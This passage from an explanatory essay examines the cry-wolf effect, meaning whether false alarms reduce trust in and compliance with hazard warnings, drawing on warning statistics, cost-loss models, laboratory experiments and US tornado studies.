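# The cry-wolf effect: how false alarms affect trust in warnings about risk

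## What a false alarm is and why sound warning systems produce many

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people to believe a warning less, or do less about it, after earlier false alarms. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who shouted "wolf" when there was none, until the villagers stopped coming. Researchers in psychology, economics, sociology and hazard management disagree about how large the effect is and whether it appears at all in real emergencies. The question matters to anyone who has to decide whether to issue a warning, including weather services, health agencies and experts on the risks of artificial intelligence. There is a case for staying silent when in doubt if false alarms reduce trust and make later warnings less useful, but otherwise silence leaves people exposed to danger for no gain.

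A typical case occurred in New Zealand in June 2026, when Wellington declared a local state of emergency because forecasters expected powerful swells to flood coastal properties. Hundreds of people evacuated. The waves came, and one buoy recorded a maximum height of around 10 metres, but flooding and damage on shore were limited, and people in the press and on social media asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, pointed out that scientists could be confident about the waves but much less so about flooding at any one spot, which depends on the tide, the shape of the seabed and small shifts in the storm. In their reading of the research, false alarms do not generally reduce people's response as long as people understand the basis for the warning. New Zealand's National Emergency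 Management Agency (NEMA), however, expects false alarms to damage its credibility, so internal advice released in its *Official Information Act request relating to impact analysis and fatigue* (2025) reserves emergency alerts to mobile phones for serious threats already under way or more than 50% likely.

### Honest errors and lies

Aesop's boy is a poor model for a forecaster because he knew there was no wolf, and the villagers who stopped coming had correctly learned that he lied. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of flooding on ten occasions and the river floods on three of them, the seven dry occasions match the forecasts. They are not evidence of dishonesty or bad forecasting, so they give nobody a reason to discount the next forecast of 30%.

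Audiences do not always make this distinction. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people in American counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked them what a false alarm is. About 41% described an event that did not turn out as predicted, though there had been reason to warn. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason. Their answers ranged from a spotter's honest mistake to "they lied to us".

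In the technical sense, a false alarm is a warning after which the predicted event does not occur in the stated place and time. The term does not imply that whoever issued the warning was at fault. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force, even if one touches down just outside it.

### Counting warnings and events

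A warning is either issued or not, and an event either occurs or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a town keeps records for 1,000 days. A dangerous event occurs on 10 of them, the local service warns on 40, and 8 of the warnings precede an event.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 8 hits | 32 false alarms | 40 |
| **No warning** | 2 missed events | 958 correct negatives | 960 |
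| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Three ratios come out of this table:

- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ all warnings = 32/40 = 80%
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all days without an event = 32/990, or about 3%
- Probability of detection = hits ÷ all events = 8/10 = 80%

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate have such similar names that even specialists mix them up. Both count the same 32 days. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* compares the rate to the share of healthy patients who test positive on a medical test. By that measure the service did well, since it issued no warning on 97% of the days when nothing happened. But residents notice that four in five warnings came to nothing, not that many uneventful days passed without a warning.

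Most of that gap exists because dangerous days are rare. Quiet days outnumber them by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on quiet days produces more false alarms than there are real events. If the service had caught all 10 events with the same 32 false alarms, its false alarm ratio would still have been 76%. If events had been half as common and the service equally skilled, the ratio would have been about 89%. The 74% that Trainor and colleagues give for US tornado warnings over a five-year period is therefore not, by itself, a sign of careless forecasting.

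Overall accuracy is not a useful measure of a warning system. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, illustrates this with the tornado forecasts that John Finley, a US Army sergeant, began in 1884. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times; he missed another 23 tornadoes. Because he also made 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, 96.6% of his forecasts were right. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That approach would have produced no false alarms, but it would also have given no warning of any tornado.

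### The warning threshold

A service could reduce its false alarms by forecasting better. It could also warn less often, but then it would miss more real events. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) uses signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, to separate the quality of the evidence from the point at which someone acts on it.

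In a simple model, a forecaster rates the evidence for a tornado on a single scale from weak to strong. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to rate higher than storms that do not, but the two groups overlap because some threatening storms produce no tornado and some unremarkable ones do. The forecaster issues a warning whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen point on the scale, called the warning threshold. Skill is the distance between the two groups. Better radar or better science can increase that distance, which can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes. Moving the threshold does not change the overlap, so raising it prevents some false alarms but also causes the forecaster to miss some tornadoes.

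The town's records allow a rough calculation. Assume, as Brooks and Correia do for tornadoes, that the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution and that both have the same spread. The 80% detection and 3% false alarm rate then fix the town's level of skill, and other thresholds at that same skill would give approximately these results:

| Threshold | Hits | Missed events | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
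|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| As recorded | 8 | 2 | 32 | 80% |
| Low | 9 | 1 | 79 | 90% |

As the threshold drops, each additional hit brings more false alarms than the one before. Going from 5 hits to 8 adds 28 false alarms, and the ninth hit adds 47 more.

American tornado warnings shifted in this way in 2012. A series of deadly tornadoes in the spring of 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, led to calls for fewer false alarms. The false alarm ratio then fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance, from 70% in 2011 to around 50% in 2013–2016, with the largest drop among weak tornadoes. Brooks and Correia found that the forecasts' underlying skill had barely changed, and infer that forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before warning. Forecasters also shortened the typical warning from about 45 minutes to 30, which explains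 part of the drop. Their model implies that, at the skill and false alarm levels of those years, each percentage point cut from the false alarm ratio lowers the probability of detection by about two points.

### When a mostly false warning is worth acting on

Where the threshold should sit depends on what each error costs. The simplest way to work this out is the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since the 1960s. Protecting yourself costs C, whether or not the event comes. If you do nothing and the event comes, you lose L. Let p be the probability of the event. Protection then costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when

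C < p × L, or equivalently p > C/L.

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100 it equals 1%, so the right course is to act on any probability above 1%. Out of 100 warnings at 1%, about 99 will be false. Acting on all of them costs 100, and it prevents one loss of 100, so 1% is the break-even point. At 2% the same spending prevents losses of 200, although 98 of the 100 warnings are still false. (A service with this threshold would not usually have a false alarm ratio as high as 99%, because many of its warnings would concern much likelier events.)

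If everybody in the town complies, the model gives the low threshold the lowest cost of the options compared here, even though nine in ten of its warnings are false. Never protecting costs 1,000, from 10 losses of 100 each, and protecting every day also costs 1,000. Following the recorded warnings costs 240, made up of 40 for protection and 200 for the two missed events. The high threshold, with a false alarm ratio of only 44%, costs 509. The low threshold costs 188, and no other threshold at this level of skill does noticeably better.

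That conclusion depends heavily on the stakes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, takes a cost-loss ratio of one tenth as typical for users of weather warnings. At that ratio, with a loss of 10 instead of 100, never protecting costs the town 100, the high and the recorded thresholds each cost about 60, and the low threshold costs 98, only 2 less than never protecting. Residents with different stakes would want different thresholds, but a siren has to use the same threshold for all of them.

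Frequent warnings are harder to justify for very rare events. Warnings save money on average only if the number of warnings per event stays below the probability of detection multiplied by L/C. For the town that limit is 80 warnings per event, and the service issues four. But forecasts typically catch a smaller share of events as the events become more extreme. Stephenson shows that as this share approaches zero, so does the limit, and a service must then warn far less often than the events occur if its warnings are to save money. So a large possible loss justifies frequent warnings only if they also have a fair chance of catching the event. Stephenson adds that people who care more about avoiding a ruinous total than about the average should accept more false alarms. In an example with one dangerous day in 30, average losses are lowest at a false alarm rate of 8%, but unusually large losses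 are smallest at a rate of 23%.

This model assumes that the only cost of a false alarm is C, the cost of protection. If a false alarm also makes people less likely to act next time, the best threshold can lie above the cost-loss ratio, as Roulston and Smith (2004) showed. NEMA's 50% rule seems to assume such an effect. Without it, a 50% threshold suits a danger whose loss is only twice the cost of protection, and most people would value their lives at more than twice the trouble of moving to higher ground. The agency can defend the rule for phone alerts only if other channels carry the less certain warnings, or if false alarms seriously reduce later compliance.

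### Trust, intention and compliance

Studies of the damage false alarms do measure different things. Some measure trust in the warning agency. Others measure stated intentions, meaning what people say they would do if a warning came. Compliance is what people actually do, and it can differ from both. Someone with little trust in the forecasters may still go down to the basement because it takes only two minutes, while someone who trusts them completely may be unable to evacuate for lack of a car. Trainor and colleagues asked people, within a month of a real event, whether they had taken protective action. The answers depend on memory and honesty, but they are better evidence about compliance than answers to a hypothetical question.

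The value of a warning depends on whether people comply with it. Sättele, Bründl and Straub, in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, describe a model that Elisabeth Paté-Cornell proposed in 1986 for fire alarms in buildings, in which effectiveness depends on both the probability that the system detects the fire and the probability that people obey the alarm. Suppose the town's service detects 80% of events and half the residents comply. A resident then has a 40% chance of being protected in an event. Lowering the threshold raises detection to 90%, but if the additional false alarms cut compliance from 50% to 44%, the chance of protection stays at about 40%, so a modest cry-wolf effect would be enough to remove the benefit of the lower threshold.

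Warning fatigue differs from the cry-wolf effect, although NEMA's advice treats them as the same thing. Warning fatigue is a fall in response caused by the number of warnings, whether or not they were false. Sutton and Wood (2025), in *Opting Out*, used interviews and surveys with American emergency managers, and survey answers from the public, to find out what people mean by warning fatigue. They identified the frequency, relevance and content of alerts as causes. People become desensitised, complain, or switch the alerts off.

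Accurate alerts, like false ones, can make people pay less attention to later warnings. In *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, testimony to the US Congress, Sutton (2025) noted that Texas has the highest rate of people opting out of phone alerts and also issues the most AMBER Alerts, which concern abducted children and routinely go to the entire state. The child really is missing, but most recipients are hundreds of miles away and can do nothing. Sutton adds that nobody knows whether fatigue is why people opt out, and a comparison between states could not show whether it is. An online experiment in *The Fog of Warnings* provides firmer evidence. People who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it, even though they had received no false alarms.

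Fatigue and the cry-wolf effect call for different remedies. An agency can reduce fatigue, which can occur even when every message is true, by sending fewer messages and aiming them at the people concerned. It can reduce a cry-wolf effect by improving its forecasts or explaining afterwards why the event did not happen. Raising the threshold for issuing warnings reduces both their number and the share that are false, so if people respond better afterwards, the agency cannot tell from that alone which effect had been discouraging them.

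## What laboratory experiments show about false alarms and trust

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms each person experiences and then measure the response. Most of these experiments start from the idea that trust is learned, which draws on work the psychologist William Estes published in 1976. On this account, people roughly estimate an alarm's reliability from how often it has been true and respond to the next one in proportion, so repeated false alarms make them less likely to respond.

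The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) many later researchers cite, studied the effect by measuring fear. Participants were told that they would receive an electric shock, the experimenter cancelled it, and then a second threat followed. Breznitz counted a drop in fear the second time as a false alarm effect. In some of the experiments, three successive warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point before it came. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective behaviour are related, so in the next experiment he used the instructions to change when people decided. If people outside the laboratory also decide at the first warning, their memory of the last false alarm may matter most when they know least about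 the new danger.

Fear is an imperfect measure of trust, however, because it can fall while the danger stays the same. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also had to do a stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. They then relaxed and, judging by their heart rates, feared the shock less, although it was just as certain as before. Cancelling a threat presumably brings relief too, so people who react more calmly to the next threat may not doubt it. Later experiments mostly measured what people did.

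### Responding in proportion

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-nothing strategy. More urgent alarms and a harder main task changed response rates only modestly. The work, which Bliss published with Gilson and Deaton in 1995, is the clearest support for the simplest form of the learning account.

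Psychologists call this pattern probability matching, and it is a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to answer every alarm when more than half are true and none when fewer than half are. If missing a true alarm is far worse than answering a false one, answering every alarm can be best even when most are false, as in the cost-loss model. The students had learned how reliable the alarms were, but most of them did not make the best use of that knowledge.

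Average response rates can also make matching look more common than it is. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant control room. An alarm flagged containers that might hold a faulty product, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to send each one for rework. At the same time, they had to do mental arithmetic to order supplies. The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were, from roughly 5% of containers to 82%, which raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%.

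In the first experiment, 56 students had no way of checking an alarm. By the second half, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of all alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all. More than 60% of the students adopted an extreme strategy, either answering or ignoring at least nine alarms in ten, even though the group averages at the lower end look a lot like matching. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 students ignored almost every alarm, 16 answered some, and three answered almost all.

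Ignoring the alarms was sensible under the rules of this experiment. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a fault or intervened unnecessarily. With 10% true alarms, a student who ignored them all would be right 90% of the time and would have more attention left for the arithmetic. The groups with mostly unreliable alarms did complete more arithmetic. The same behaviour could be disastrous in a real plant, where a missed fault may do much more harm than an unnecessary intervention. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm where misses are that harmful and operators cannot check the alarms.

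### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could check the underlying data before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Nobody in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored nearly all of them.

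As a result, students in the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They were also more cautious than the payments justified. Without checking, ignoring an alarm that is 10% likely to be true carries the same risk of error as responding to one that is 90% likely to be true. Students often accepted that risk when the error would be a needless response, but they checked when it would be a missed fault.

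Nearly doubling the length of a check, to about 14 seconds, made little difference in the third experiment, where only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Giving everyone another task in the fourth experiment mattered more. Three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarms ignored over 90% of them, and as a group those 12 ignored far more alarms than the other students did. So how people respond to unreliable alarms depends partly on whether they have the means and time to check whether the current alarm is true.

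Air traffic controllers receive alerts but can usually also see the aircraft on their screens. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. Often they had already redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

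This evidence comes from working professionals, but it compares centres that may differ in other ways. In one exception, which fits the results from the simulated plant, controllers complied less with alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise, even though they depended more on the system to tell them about it. The controllers' resistance to false alarms may therefore come in large part from their own view of the traffic. Members of the public who hear a siren rarely have such good information to check it against.

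### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested something closer to a weather warning than the alarms that plant operators respond to many times an hour. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze, a cost-loss ratio of 20%. Most also received advice from a computerised aid, and some of these students saw the probability of freezing as well. Students who played well earned a few real dollars.

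The experiment varied the aid's warning threshold from a 10% to a 40% probability of freezing. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account, with results for 354 students, including a control group that received no advice. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights in every group, so the number of freezes the aid missed can be calculated from the other figures.

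| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Missed freezes | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

The compliance score compares how often students made the decision the aid recommended with how often the control group would have made the same decision without the advice. A score of 1 means that the advice had no overall influence. The cost is the average amount a student's choices would cost given the true probabilities, so luck on individual nights doesn't affect it.

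Going from 29 false alarms to 38 reduced the compliance score from 1.16 to 1.05, a moderate cry-wolf effect of about half a standard deviation. Among students who received advice alone, LeClerc found that reducing the false alarms from 29 to 18 did not significantly change compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. When the false alarms fell to eight, the compliance score dropped to 1.00, although trust in the forecasts was as high as in any group. At that level, the aid failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 nights when it froze. Writers can therefore cite this experiment as evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, which is correct between 29 and 38 false alarms, or that fewer false alarms do not increase it, which is correct below 29.

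The rising share of false alarms may not fully explain the drop at the top of the range. That share rose by only four percentage points, from 64% to 68%, while the number of recommendations rose from 45 to 56. An aid that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 provides very little information, and students may have stopped paying attention for that reason. The additional recommendations were also bad advice, since salting does not pay when the probability of freezing is under 20%. Students who saw the probabilities could notice this, and the drop was larger among them (from 1.20 to 1.06) than among students with advice alone (from 1.11 to 1.05). At least some of the drop may therefore reflect sound judgement about particular nights rather than lost trust.

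Showing the probability of freezing worked better than cutting false alarms. With the threshold at 20%, adding the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and reduced the average cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with a best possible $920. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but the difference was only marginally significant. When the roads stay clear, the advice "apply salt" looks mistaken, but a forecast of a "25% chance of freezing" does not.

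Explaining the advice did much less. In an earlier version of the game, the aid recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and 25 of those recommendations were false alarms. Students followed it for three nights on average before giving up. LeClerc then told some students exactly how the aid weighed the cost of salt against the penalty, and told others that following it would pay in the long run even though it would often seem wrong. Neither explanation improved trust or the average quality of decisions. This is some evidence against the view that people will tolerate false alarms once they understand the basis for a warning. It may matter whether they learn the general rule or the chance of the event on that particular night.

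### Past false alarms against the present forecast

Students in the road-salting game could only salt or not salt, and a small loss of trust might not change that choice. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) therefore used a finer measure, the most that people would pay for protection. It also used a larger and more varied group, 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, who played an online game of ten rounds, each representing a season. In every round, players had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had no protection. They stated the most they would pay after seeing a forecast such as "70% extreme", which came with a warning if the figure was 60% or more.

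At the end, the computer picked one round to count for real money and drew a random price for protection. Players who had offered at least that much bought protection at the drawn price. Their offer determined only whether they bought, not what they paid, so they had no reason to understate what protection was worth to them.

For the first nine rounds, one group received accurate probabilities, a second received forecasts that often overstated the risk, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. False alarms made up 13% of all rounds in the accurate group and 48% in the second group, while missed events made up 47% in the third. Nobody knew in advance how good their forecasts would be. In the tenth round everyone received an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared the average offers.

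| Forecasts in rounds 1 to 9 | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to missed events | 349 | 202 |

A history of false alarms reduced the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions in psychology. The probability in the current forecast mattered much more, with effects of up to 1.09 standard deviations. People who had received false alarms raised their offers for higher probabilities as steeply as people who had received accurate forecasts.

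This discount is far smaller than expected under the learning account. The experiment was designed so that about 43% of warnings would precede an extreme season in the group prone to false alarms, compared with about 72% in the accurate group. A player who cared only about average winnings and judged warnings only by this record would therefore offer around 145 points less in the first group. The actual reduction was about a sixth of that. Nine rounds is not much experience, and players may reasonably have also given weight to the stated probability. Still, the forecasts in the group prone to false alarms were misleading, so a larger loss of trust would have been justified. A poor record seems to matter less when people see a specific probability than it did with Bliss's alarms, which gave none.

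False alarms had no effect on offers when there was no warning. Manzey and colleagues similarly found that students who received many false alarms continued to trust the system when it gave no warning. Missed events led people to pay more for protection both after a warning (by 0.15 standard deviations) and without one (by 0.23). They also made people less sensitive to the stated probability after a warning, which could lead them to spend too much on protection against unlikely dangers.

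This can be reconciled with the road-salting experiment, where the aid that missed the most freezes had the least influence, because the compliance score there also counted following advice not to salt. A student who began salting against the aid's advice after an unexpected freeze would score as less compliant while taking more precautions. Missed events may therefore lead people to trust a system less but protect themselves more.

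The experiments also offer evidence on whether trust recovers. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offer about as much as false alarms in the last three, and concluded that people do not regain lost trust in a warning. But the same result would occur if people judged the warning by its average accuracy so far. An early false alarm would lower that average as much as a late one, and accurate warnings could still raise it again. LeClerc found more direct evidence of lasting damage. Students who began with very inaccurate temperature forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved, although those forecasts contained errors of every kind, not just false alarms.

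### Stakes, rarity, neighbours and fear

People in the simulated plant, the road-salting game and the game of ten seasons had only small amounts of money at stake, which could bias the results in either direction. People may tolerate more false alarms when the danger is real, because someone who ignores a flood warning may drown. But following the advice in the road-salting game took one click and $1,000 of imaginary money, whereas evacuating can mean losing days of wages and spending an unpleasant night in a shelter. Someone who has done that for nothing has a stronger reason to remember the false alarm.

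A more serious difference is that real warnings are rare. The students in the simulated plant practised on 100 containers with immediate feedback, then received an exact table of the system's hits and errors. Few residents of a town ever get such a record. If one warning in ten is true, about 35% of people will have experienced only false alarms after ten independent warnings (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). They may conclude that the warnings are worthless even if they learn well from their experience. LeClerc cites research in which people who learned about a risk through experience judged it less likely than people who read a description of it. The learning account may therefore hold for the public too, even if neighbours who live under the same siren end up with very different beliefs.

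Participants in the experiments also decided alone at a computer, whereas people who hear a real warning can ask a relative, look at the street or wait to see whether their neighbours leave. Talking to others and watching what they do may correct one person's mistaken distrust of the warning, but that distrust may also spread to them.

Fear was central to Breznitz's work but had little place in the later experiments, and outside the laboratory it does not always decline along with trust. The magazine Nautilus reported on Carnation, a town in Washington State where the dam-failure sirens have repeatedly given false alarms. One resident, Becker, became so anxious about the siren that she leaves town every Wednesday. She said she would now respond to it with a "rush of panic" and then wait to find out whether it was real. Students in the simulated plant lost only about eight seconds and some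 progress on their arithmetic when they checked an alarm, but people below a failing dam who wait to check could lose the time they need to reach higher ground.

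## Tornado warnings: false alarms, sheltering and deaths

Tornado warnings in the United States allow researchers to test the cry-wolf effect in tens of thousands of cases where the danger is real. *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) reports that the National Weather Service issued about 57,500 tornado warnings between 1998 and 2017, and that roughly three-quarters were false alarms. Officials advise people to take shelter at once. Most people can do that without leaving the building, but those in cars and mobile homes need to find sturdier shelter elsewhere. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why, so people have to judge from what they see and hear around them.

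In July 2011, two months after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, *Do we warn too much* (Davies, 2011) quoted a nurse there who said of the constant warnings and sirens that "it's hard to take them seriously". Davies had heard many similar comments but knew of no solid study of warning fatigue and tornadoes. Two economists had already looked for a cry-wolf effect in tornado casualty records.

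### Deaths and injuries where false alarms are common

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, reasoned that if false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill and injure more people in places that have had many false alarms. For tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they calculated the false alarm ratio in the area each one struck. They tried several sizes of area and lengths of period because none was obviously the right one. In *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, a presentation of the wider research, Simmons describes the measure as a "recent, local" ratio and mentions six definitions of it.

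They then used regression to compare tornadoes that were similar in other measured ways but struck places with different ratios. According to the presentation, these other factors included the tornado's strength and path length, the time of day and year, the economies and demographics of the counties it crossed, and whether a warning was in effect and how far ahead it came. Because most tornadoes hurt nobody and a few hurt many people, the economists used models designed for counts, in which each factor multiplies the expected number of casualties.

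A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm ratio, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The increase was statistically significant under all six definitions of the ratio, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of area or period. The presentation gives smaller estimates of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries.

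In Simmons and Sutter's model, false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size, so moving the threshold for issuing warnings in either direction would lose about as many lives as it saved. They therefore did not conclude that the Weather Service should warn less often. Better forecasting could still help. They credit the fall in the national false alarm ratio over those years with preventing 4% to 11% of deaths.

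Cho and Kurdzo found a similar pattern when they built a model to estimate the value of weather radars. It covers tornadoes from 1998 to 2017 and counts deaths and injuries together. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(expected casualties) = 0.579 × F − 0.815 × W + other terms.

F is the local false alarm ratio, from 0 to 1, and W is 1 if there was a warning and 0 otherwise. The other terms cover the number of people in the tornado's path, the energy of its winds and the share of people living in mobile homes. Raising F by 0.1, or ten percentage points, multiplies expected casualties by e^0.0579, or about 1.06. Allowing for sampling error, the increase is between 3% and 9%. A warning multiplies expected casualties by e^−0.815, or 0.44, so it prevents more than half of them.

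The estimate was almost the same for tornadoes after September 2007 alone, none of which Simmons and Sutter had studied. However, Cho and Kurdzo calculated the false alarm ratios from all the warnings in each of two long periods, before and after October 2007. The ratio for a tornado in 2009 therefore includes warnings from 2016, which cannot have affected how people responded to that tornado. Their result confirms that casualties are higher where false alarms are common, but it is weaker evidence that the false alarms are the cause.

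Casualties also measure compliance only indirectly, since neither study observed whether anyone took shelter. For false alarms to raise the death toll by reducing trust, people have to notice them, respond less to the next warning, and then be in the path of a tornado. Deaths can also rise for reasons unrelated to trust. According to Simmons, about 43% of tornado deaths occur in mobile homes, which made up only 7.6% of American housing in 2000. Someone who heeds a warning in a mobile home may have nowhere safe to go. A small number of tornadoes also account for most of the deaths. Of 50,445 tornadoes between 1950 and 2007, only 1,288 killed anyone, and 228 of those caused two-thirds of the deaths. Casualty records are still useful, because preventing casualties is the purpose of a warning and the records do not depend on what survivors remember or choose to admit.

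By a rough calculation, compliance would have to fall by about a twentieth to produce these numbers, a change that residents might never notice. Suppose that the benefit of a warning is proportional to the number of people who comply. In the radar model, a tornado that would cause 100 casualties without a warning causes about 44 with one, so compliance prevents 56. If a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio raises the 44 by 6%, to 47, compliance prevents 53, which is about a twentieth fewer.

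### What people did when a warning came

Trainor and colleagues interviewed people by telephone after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between June 2008 and July 2010, and asked whether they had taken protective action. The researchers compared the answers with each county's recorded false alarm ratio, averaged over three years including the year of the event.

People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted. The coefficient was B = −0.020 per percentage point in a logistic regression, a model of the odds of acting, meaning the probability that someone acts divided by the probability that they do not. Ten more points therefore multiply the odds by

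e^(10 × −0.020) = e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82,

with a margin of error from about 0.71 to 0.94. If 70% of people act in one county, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.82 gives 1.91, which means that 66% would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. That is about one person in seventeen fewer, close to the fall in compliance that the casualty figures would require.

The difference was larger for sheltering than for milder responses. A ten-point increase in the false alarm ratio was associated with 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing, and 24% lower odds of seeking information or protecting property rather than doing nothing. People without a family emergency plan had less than half the odds of acting of those with one, as large a gap as the predicted difference for nearly 40 points on the false alarm ratio.

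People's beliefs about false alarms, however, did not predict whether they took protective action. When the interviewers asked how often false alarms happened locally, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% answered 1 or 2, although most areas had recorded false alarm ratios above 50%. The recorded ratio did not predict these answers once the model included other factors. People with more trust in their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, but they were not significantly more likely to act.

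This doesn't fit well with the learning account, in which people's beliefs about an alarm determine their response. False alarms may weaken the habit of sheltering without changing what people say about the warnings. The recorded ratio might also be a proxy for some other difference between the counties.

Part of the mismatch may come from the question, because people disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 7% thought it meant a siren test or malfunction, 8.5% could not say what it was, and 2% said there was no such thing. Someone who counts only faulty sirens can truthfully report few false alarms in a county where most warnings are not followed by a tornado, and a tornado that just misses the warned area may seem more like a near miss than a false alarm. The question was also about how often false alarms happen, whereas the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false.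 If a county has two warnings a year and both are false, its ratio is 100%, but a resident may reasonably consider two a year rare.

Trainor and colleagues believed they had the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false alarm ratio and protective action, but they urged considerable caution in interpreting it. The response rate was only 11%, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of people in the counties surveyed. Everyone in a county shares the same recorded ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different values. An ordinary logistic regression treats the interviews as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

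The events also differed, since some counties had just had a violent tornado, while the warning in Tulsa and Denver was a false alarm. The regression did not adjust for the strength of the tornado, and each county's false-alarm ratio included the year of the event. People in some counties with high ratios may have done less because they looked outside and saw nothing threatening.

### Trust, intentions and a survey that found no effect

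*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) summarises two other studies that linked people's beliefs about warnings to their response. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that false alarms and missed events lowered both trust in the National Weather Service and people's intentions to respond to future tornadoes. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed undergraduates in Nebraska and found that those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. On average, the students put the false alarm ratio at 45%, well below the true national figure.

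These results fit the learning account, but they do not show that false alarms caused the distrust. People who already distrust forecasters may remember more of their mistakes, and Trainor and colleagues suspected that trust and the perceived false alarm ratio influence each other. Ripberger and colleagues also measured whether people intended to comply with warnings, not whether they actually did.

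In July and August 2016, Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 adults online in 12 south-eastern states, where tornadoes are especially deadly, to compare beliefs, official records and reported behaviour. About a quarter lived in mobile homes. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 0 to 100, respondents answered 39 on average, which the researchers treat as a perceived false alarm ratio of 39%. The recorded ratio in their counties over the previous five years averaged 87%. As in the earlier telephone survey, perceived and recorded ratios were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.01.

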